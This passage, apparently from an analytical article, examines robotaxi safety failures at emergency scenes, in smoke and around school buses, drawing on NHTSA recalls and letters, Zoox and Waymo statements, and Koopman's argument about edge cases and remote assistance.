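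A second recall on the same day concerned a crash in May. A police officer had signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped as directed. When passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, it pulled forward into another vehicle. A rule that a person is still there when something passes in front of them could flag similar moments in a log.

### Emergency scenes and smoke

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise and respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter groups these incidents together, so it doesn't establish which were perception errors. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect it, or detected it but found no way to move aside. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin in March, a police officer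 got into a Waymo that was in the way and drove it into a car park, but that doesn't explain why the car was there.

The Zoox case is clearer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that came upon a fire on 20 June. Thick smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. The car drove in, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software may not detect heavy smoke or respond to it. The company said its software update adds an ability to detect heavy smoke in certain situations, according to a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

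Zoox looked for similar events and concluded that this was the only one. That conclusion depends on how Zoox searched. A search for hard braking, calls for help or smoke in the detector's own outputs could have missed drives through smoke that ended without incident.

An earlier Zoox recall involved an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas, where one of the company's robotaxis hit a car that had approached the robotaxi's lane from a driveway and stopped. Zoox attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction", according to The Verge Today. The robotaxi mispredicted what the other car would do, so comparing its detections with ground truth might not have revealed a problem.

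### Is a fire scene an edge case?

Companies often use "edge case" for situations that their cars handle badly. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) applies Waymo's use of the term to events after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, when robotaxis blocked junctions and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. The term can suggest that a failure was too unusual to expect. NHTSA rejected that excuse in its letter, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that failing to detect and respond to them is a "functional insufficiency".

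In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also objects to companies using the term "edge case" to play down failures, but defines it differently. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. A fire scene can therefore be an edge case for a car even if it is an ordinary event in the city. This fits the Zoox recall well. But Koopman also argues that any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect shows that it has met an edge case, which makes the definition hard to test. The definition also explains little about the school buses, which the cars detected and stopped for before driving on.

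Koopman's main argument is that developers can't collect every rare situation and every unusual combination of common ones, because there are too many. A training set can omit a dangerous situation, just as a sample of a million lottery tickets probably won't contain a grand prize. Koopman cites the school buses as an example of how training on a known case may also fail. The assistant's wrong answer in January shows that training wasn't the only problem in the school bus case.

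Fleet growth makes rare failures more frequent even if the software doesn't get worse. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, a failure that happens once in 10 million miles would occur every five weeks on average, or every two and a half weeks if the weekly mileage doubled.

### Remote assistance and the companies' reply

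Koopman concludes that remote assistants must handle some of the cases that training doesn't cover. This works only if the car asks for help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene and has the time and means to act, and the company limits the harm from assistants' mistakes. In the January school bus case, the car asked for help, but the assistant's mistake caused the failure. In the autumn school bus cases, the cars' software determined that they should move, and they drove on without asking for help.

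The first condition is the hardest to meet when the car is confident but wrong. Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not request help when it most needs it. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026), a US senator, writes that companies' policies and required qualifications for the assistants vary widely.

Waymo declined to comment on the regulator's letter about emergency scenes, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). It did defend the November recalls, telling Gizmodo, Wilkins' source, that they were standard steps in refining its technology and that its data show it is making roads safer. It also refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving during school bus hours. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands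 of school bus encounters a week and do better around buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district.

The crash data support Waymo's broader claim, and a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average while repeating a particular dangerous mistake. The school bus comparison is weaker because human drivers in Austin vastly outnumber Waymos. Two dozen violations by Waymos against 10,000 by human drivers doesn't show which is safer unless we also know how often each encounters a stopped school bus.
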